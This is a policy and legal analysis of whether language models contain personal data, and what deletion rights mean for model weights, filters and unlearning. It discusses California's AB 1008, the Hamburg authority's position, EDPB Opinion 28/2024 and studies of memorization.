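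Even after a developer deletes every record that states a piece of personal information, a model can sometimes still infer it. In an example from the July 2025 meeting, one line in a training set says that Lucy is going to John's house on Saturday, and another gives the house's location as Washington. The model can infer that Lucy will be in Washington on Saturday, although no single record contains that fact. The experts call this "latent" information. If Lucy asks a developer to remove her whereabouts, a search for records containing both "Lucy" and "Washington" finds nothing. Deleting the line about her visit would prevent the inference only if no other page mentions the visit. Deleting the house's location would also work, but that is information about John, who may not have asked for its deletion.

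Approximate unlearning avoids retraining. The developer adjusts the weights directly so that the model behaves as if it had never been trained on the data. But the information stored in a model is entangled, so removing knowledge about bioweapons, for example, may make the model worse at science generally, or even at writing essays.

Approximate methods also lack the guarantee of exact unlearning, so the developer has to test whether they worked. The test depends on the purpose, since it may be enough for copyright that the model no longer repeats a text word for word, while privacy requires that it not reveal the fact in any wording. One expert stressed that such tests yield probabilities rather than a yes or no. If a model gives out an address once in a thousand attempts, a test with a hundred attempts will miss it about 90% of the time.

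The last option is output suppression. A filter may check the user's question before it reaches the model, or the answer before it reaches the user. The developer can also add standing instructions to the system, or fine-tune the model so that it does not output certain information it stores. Smith at one point defines suppression as leaving the model unadjusted, which is not quite consistent with including fine-tuning, since fine-tuning changes the weights. Even after fine-tuning, the information may still be in the model. Users can sometimes get around suppression with cleverly worded requests, known as jailbreaks. At least one expert concluded that what a model stores matters even if the model would not normally output it.

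### Matching the measure to the complaint

Suppression and retraining solve different problems. Italy's Garante objected that OpenAI had trained on personal data without identifying a legal ground. Even a perfect filter would not resolve that objection, because OpenAI would already have used the data. A filter also wouldn't resolve the objection of a Brazilian who doesn't want Meta to train on her photos.

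If Ruiz only wants a chatbot to stop telling strangers where she lives, retraining may not be enough. The address could still come from a web search or a user's prompt, or the model could infer it from other facts about her. She needs a filter on the answers, and she may not care whether the address was ever in the training data. A regulator that orders a company to "delete" personal data from its AI product should specify whether the company must remove the data from training, keep it out of answers, or both.

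The experts at the second roundtable agreed that developers were not yet routinely using exact or approximate unlearning, and that most relied on suppression filters. They attributed this to cost, the difficulty of finding all the relevant data and the risk of making the model worse. In November 2024, the first group had similarly said that developers mainly used data cleaning and alignment (training a model to behave in desired ways) and added output filters.

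Both accounts rely on what a few researchers know, not on a survey of developers. They fit what Cross-Border Data Forum reported in March 2026 about Meta's return to training in Europe. It named de-identification of the data and output filtering as technical safeguards and didn't mention unlearning. One company's practice can't confirm a claim about the industry. But if the experts are right about other developers too, someone who objects only after training can usually hope for an output filter, and perhaps for the developer to leave her data out of the next model.

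## Does a language model itself contain personal data?

If a model contains personal data, a person's right to deletion may apply to its weights, and filtering the model's output may not be enough to comply. If it doesn't, the right applies only to training files, prompts and answers. California's legislature took up the question in 2024, and European authorities published conflicting positions the same year.

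### California's Assembly Bill 1008

In June 2024, California's AB 1008 still listed model weights among the formats in which personal information can exist. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1008 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2024) reports two arguments from the bill's author, Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. She argued that generative models can reproduce long passages of their training data, and that text generators are effectively compressed files, so a business could use one to send personal information to a buyer. Industry groups objected that weights are mathematical values and that nobody can get information about an identifiable person from them.

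Bauer-Kahan agreed to drop the reference to weights. The final text of the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1008* (2024) instead lists "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information", alongside compressed and encrypted files. The opponents were not satisfied, and on 6 September the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and seven other groups asked Governor Newsom to veto the bill, arguing that weights are "just numbers".

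This is a weak argument, because a scanned CV is also just numbers when a computer stores it. The Chamber's point about compression is better. Bauer-Kahan relied on a technical paper showing that a trained model can help compress other files, but it doesn't follow that the model is a compressed copy of its own training data.

The new wording is too broad if read literally. A chatbot that finds Ana Ruiz's address through a live web search is "capable of outputting" it even if the model never learned it, so the clause covers almost every chatbot and doesn't settle whether the weights contain personal data.

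An analysis prepared for the Assembly's final vote suggests that lawmakers cared mostly about outputs. As Francis and colleagues report, it lists four ways for a business to meet a deletion request:

- filter the system's inputs and outputs;
- leave the person's information out of the training data;
- fine-tune the model so that the system doesn't output the information;
- change the model's parameters directly for the same purpose.

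Francis and colleagues infer that the bill does not necessarily treat models as containing personal information. This is plausible, since a filter alone would apparently be enough to comply. But the analysis is not part of the statute, and a regulator or court could read the clause more strictly.

### FPF's letter and blog post

In its letter of 11 September 2024, the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) said the bill left unclear which kinds of AI it covered and whether it applied to individual models or only to the systems built around them. FPF then summarized a discussion paper in which Hamburg's data protection authority concluded that language models store no personal data, but said that it "does not endorse or disclaim" the paper's findings. FPF asked California's privacy agency and attorney general to confer with other regulators, including France's, which was already studying when a model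 counts as anonymous.

FPF also noted that Bauer-Kahan and the Hamburg authority might both be right about the technology. Models can reproduce some personal information, as she said, even if nobody can ever "fully" reconstruct the training data, as Hamburg said. FPF didn't take this further, but it counts against Hamburg's conclusion. The definition of personal data doesn't require full reconstruction, so one retrievable address is enough to meet it.

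According to the blog post that followed the signing, if models contain personal information, a company that buys or licenses one may take on the same duties as the buyer of a large personal database. Francis and colleagues present both sides and again don't choose between them. That was defensible in autumn 2024, when the European authorities had not yet agreed on a position, but it gave companies little to act on.

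### Hamburg's "no"

The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information's *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) begins with tokenization. A tokenizer splits the name "Mia Müller" into "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", which also occur in other words. In training, the model learns that "ller" often follows "Mü". The authority regards this as a fact about language, not about Mia Müller.

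The authority then compares tokens with items that the EU's Court of Justice has treated as personal data, such as IP addresses and vehicle identification numbers. Someone with the right records can use those items to identify a particular person, but can't use a token or its embedding that way. The authority accepts that researchers have extracted training data from models, but it doubts that such attacks count under EU law, which considers only means of identification that are lawful and don't take disproportionate effort.

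People can therefore demand access, correction or deletion for a system's inputs and outputs, but not for the model. It also follows that another organization may lawfully use a model even if its developer trained it unlawfully.

Denmark's authority assumed in 2023 that a model is not personal data, but other authorities disagree. Baden-Württemberg's authority said in October 2024 that numbers which encode data may identify a person, according to A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI*. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, says that models store what they learn in their parameters, so deleting personal data from a model "may be difficult or impossible".

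### Rosenthal's "it depends"

In *Language models with and without personal data* (2024), David Rosenthal, a lawyer at the Swiss firm VISCHER, objects that the Hamburg data protection authority examined single tokens and ignored what the whole model does with them. OpenAI's GPT-4o reliably answered 14 June 1946 when asked for Donald Trump's birthday, with no attack and no web search. The date was not in the question, so it must have come from the model.

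Rosenthal concludes that whether a language model contains personal data depends partly on who handles it. On his reading of EU case law, information is personal data only for those who can reasonably be expected to identify the person. With a language model, they also need a prompt, which he compares to a key, to bring the information out. A company that uses a model only to reformat invoices has no reason to write such prompts, so for that company the model contains no personal data. The provider of a public chatbot must expect questions about people, so for that provider the same model may contain personal data.

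The first step of his test is to establish who writes the prompts and who sees the answers. The second is to ask whether those people are reasonably likely to obtain personal data that wasn't in the prompt, and to identify the person it is about. The third is to vary the wording and the randomness setting. An answer that stays the same is probably in the model, whereas one that keeps changing is probably a guess.

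Rosenthal tried the third step on the privacy activist Max Schrems. GPT-4o always gave October 1987 as the month and year of birth, but the day was the 3rd, 9th, 11th or 14th depending on the settings and wording. Rosenthal infers that the model had learned a month and year and was inventing the day. But when he asked about "Maximilian" Schrems, the model gave the 11th fairly consistently, which fits that inference less well.

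The step isn't conclusive in either direction. A model might consistently guess someone's nationality from their surname without having learned anything about that person. But the step does separate the question of whether a model contains personal data from the question of whether its answers are personal data. Hamburg's critics can easily confuse the two, because an answer can be personal data even when the model made it up.

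### The European Data Protection Board's test

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) adopted a common position, *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects*, on 17 December 2024 at the request of Ireland's data protection authority. The opinion rejects the view that models are always anonymous. Personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, even though these are mathematical objects. Some models can never be anonymous, such as one fine-tuned to imitate a particular person's voice.

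For other models trained on personal data, the authorities must decide case by case. A model is anonymous only if two likelihoods are both "insignificant" for any person whose data the developer used in training:

- that somebody could extract that person's data directly from the model;
- that somebody could obtain the data through queries, whether on purpose or by accident.

The assessment of whether a model is anonymous covers "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the company or anyone else to identify people. A model that anyone can download therefore needs stronger evidence than one that only a firm's employees can reach. Authorities should look at how the developer chose and cleaned its data, whether it used techniques such as differential privacy, and how it tested the model. Passing a test against a known attack proves resistance only to that attack. Output measures may reduce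 the likelihood of obtaining personal data through queries but may do nothing to prevent its direct extraction from the model. If the developer's documents don't support its claim of anonymity, the authority may find that the developer has failed its duty to demonstrate compliance.

The words "any person" make this a demanding test. A developer that trained on billions of web pages would have to rule out meaningful leakage of data about anyone mentioned on them, including celebrities whose birthdays the model outputs when asked. A general-purpose chatbot model seems unlikely to pass, although the EDPB doesn't say so. The digital rights network EDRi complained about such gaps in *The EDPB's Rorschach Test* (2025), arguing that everyone could see what they wanted in the opinion.

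The EDPB also differs from Hamburg on unlawful training. If personal data remain in the model, a company that deploys it should first check whether the developer obtained the data lawfully. If the model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to its later operation, and the earlier breach shouldn't affect that operation.

### Yeong Zee Kin's guest post

In 2025 FPF published *Nature of Data in Pre-Trained Large Language Models*, in which Yeong Zee Kin argues that language models do not themselves contain personal data. Yeong heads the Singapore Academy of Law and is a senior fellow at FPF, but FPF states that the post reflects only his opinion.

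He begins, as Hamburg did, with split names. A tokenizer may cut "Edward" into "ed" and "ward", which the model also uses to build "edit" and "forward". He then considers names that the tokenizer keeps whole. The model's vocabulary, the table that gives each token its number, might include "Coleman". The token could be part of the name of the tennis player Coleman Wong or of Coleman Street, where Yeong's office is, but the table doesn't link it to either.

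Yeong argues that the weights hold patterns about which words tend to occur together, not records that someone can look up. A model may reproduce personal data, but he considers this different from retrieval because the output is generated by probability and is often incomplete or in different words. He concludes that what the model stores "loses the quality of personal data". He still accepts that developers need a legal ground for training and should guard against leaks.

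In a note, FPF's editor tells readers to interpret that conclusion "primarily within the framework of Singapore's Personal Data Protection Act". Yeong takes his definition of personal data from both Singaporean and British law, so without the note a European reader could easily have assumed that the conclusion also applied under the GDPR.

Yeong's own example causes trouble for his argument. He observes that ChatGPT can say, without searching the web, that Singapore's first prime minister, Lee Kuan Yew, lived at 38 Oxley Road. The user supplies the name and the model supplies the address. The vocabulary can't connect the two, as Yeong rightly says, so the connection must be in the weights. Yet he also writes that training "does not learn the associations of datapoints". (Lee died in 2015 and the GDPR doesn't protect the dead, but a model can learn a living person's address in the same way.)

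Yeong's remaining claim is that probabilistic reproduction isn't retrieval. This is correct as a description of the technology, but its legal importance is doubtful. A model that assigns nearly all the probability to each token of an address will give the same address almost every time. The GDPR's definition of personal data includes false information about people and doesn't mention records or reliable retrieval. Yeong's argument depends on the law requiring one or the other, but he cites no such requirement.

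### How much do models memorize?

Yeong attributes memorization to repetition, noting that Lee's address was all over the internet and a private person's usually isn't. The International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank, makes a similar case in *LLMs Are Not Databases*. It reports that removing duplicates can cut verbatim memorization tenfold, and cites tests in which recent leading models, given a snippet of training text, continued it word for word about 1–4% of the time. Those tests mostly used ordinary text, so they don't give a rate for personal data.

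ICLE also gives a misleading memorization rate of about 0.1%. It bases this on a 2021 study of GPT-2, in which Nicholas Carlini and colleagues generated 600,000 outputs and confirmed 604 memorized passages. But the researchers checked only 1,800 of the outputs. About a third of those contained memorized text, though this rate is too high for outputs in general because the researchers had picked the ones most likely to contain it.

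Later studies found far more memorization of popular books. In 2025 A. Feder Cooper, one of the experts at FPF's second roundtable, and colleagues estimated that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 42% of the first *Harry Potter* book, well enough to reproduce a 50-token passage at least half the time. In January 2026 Cooper and other researchers reported that, from commercial products with their safeguards in place, they had recovered the same book almost word for word in varying amounts: 95.8% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4% from GPT-4.1.

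These results fit Yeong's emphasis on repetition, since copies and quotations of *Harry Potter* are widespread online. They are much harder to reconcile with Hamburg's claim that a model captures only "general patterns and correlations", because general knowledge of English would not enable a model to reproduce most of a novel.

Repetition only partly explains why models memorize text. Smith reports from FPF's first roundtable that researchers planted invented sentences in training data and found that models were more likely to memorize the longer and more surprising ones. In Carlini's study, some of the personal details GPT-2 reproduced came from a single document.

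ICLE says the reverse, that models mostly memorize predictable text, and it counts addresses and phone numbers as predictable. But only the format of a phone number is predictable, and the private part is the digits. A model can predict that a number follows "Contact me at", but it can reliably give the right number only if it has learned it.

According to *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025), most models memorize at least some training data, even if only a very small amount. A model has probably not memorized an address that appeared once in a gardening newsletter, but the developer can't know that without testing.

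### One deletion request, three answers

Suppose Ana Ruiz asks the developer of a public chatbot to delete her address, and the GDPR applies.

If the model does not contain personal data, she can ask the developer to erase the newsletter from its training files and to stop the chatbot from giving out her address, but the weights stay as they are. Other companies can keep using the model even if the training was unlawful.

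If the model does contain personal data, a filter may not be enough. As Francis and colleagues point out, the developer would also have to keep her address to block it, even though she had asked for it to be deleted. It would need to retrain the model or find an unlearning method that works, and neither would affect copies of the weights that others had already downloaded.

If the answer is "it depends", the outcome depends largely on who has to prove what. Under the EDPB's test, the developer must show that the chance of getting Ruiz's address out of the model is insignificant. Rosenthal would instead require Ruiz or the regulator to show that users are likely to ask about her and that the model contains her address. She could ask the chatbot for it in ten different ways with web search turned off. If it answers "14 Larch Road" every time, she has good evidence that the address is in the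 model. If it names a different street each time, her complaint concerns only the outputs.

The EDPB's approach seems fairer here, because the developer has the training data and can test the model thousands of times. Rosenthal's approach would also let a provider argue that nobody is likely to ask a chatbot about a private individual, such as a gardener. He concedes that this argument fails once people do ask, but a stalker may already have obtained the gardener's address by then.

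In California, Ruiz might lose before anyone decided whether the model contains personal data, because the CCPA excludes publicly available information and anyone can read the newsletter. An earlier version of AB 1008 would have removed this exclusion for data that software copies from websites in bulk, but Bauer-Kahan dropped that provision too. The right to deletion also covers only information that a business collected from the consumer herself. The bill would help Ruiz more if she had typed her address into the chatbot and the provider had then trained on her conversation.

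### The law since 2024

Before AB 1008 passed, a memo to the board of California's privacy agency, *Legislative Update and Possible Authorization for CPPA's Positions on Pending Legislation* (Mahoney, 2024), described the bill as a restatement of existing law. On that view, businesses already had to honour requests to access, correct or delete personal information in AI systems. But the memo was a staff recommendation to support the bill, and it did not explain how these duties apply to model weights.

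Californians can also find it hard to learn whether a company has their data. Researchers at two California universities sent access requests to companies including OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. Jaiyesimi and Wang, who asked the CPPA for explicit guidance, report in *Tech Policy Experts at NYU, UCLA, and USC Call On CPPA* that none of the replies addressed the question about training data.

The EU's Court of Justice gave Rosenthal's approach some support in September 2025, in *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from a bank's former shareholders and creditors. It replaced their names with codes and passed comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The Court held that coded data are not automatically personal data for a recipient that can't reasonably identify the people. But the Board's duty to inform those people depended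 on whether the Board itself could identify them, not on whether Deloitte could.

Although the case did not involve AI, it suggests that a firm with no realistic way to extract personal data from a model may hold none, even though the developer does. The EDPB wrote its opinion before the ruling and may have to narrow its references to what "another person" could do. The ruling makes little difference for a public chatbot, because anyone can enter a prompt to extract personal data.

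In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing a version of this approach into the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments. Under the proposal, information would not be personal data for an organization that can't reasonably identify the person, even if a later recipient could. In February 2026 the EDPB and the EDPS urged legislators to reject this change.

Another part of the proposal would require developers to remove any sensitive data, such as health information, that they find in their training data or "in the AI system or AI model". If removal took disproportionate effort, they could leave the data in place but would have to keep it out of the system's answers. The Commission thus assumes that a model can contain personal data.

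FPF has remained neutral on whether personal data exist within a model. In her summary of the July 2025 roundtable, Smith writes that its takeaways "do not take a position" on the question.
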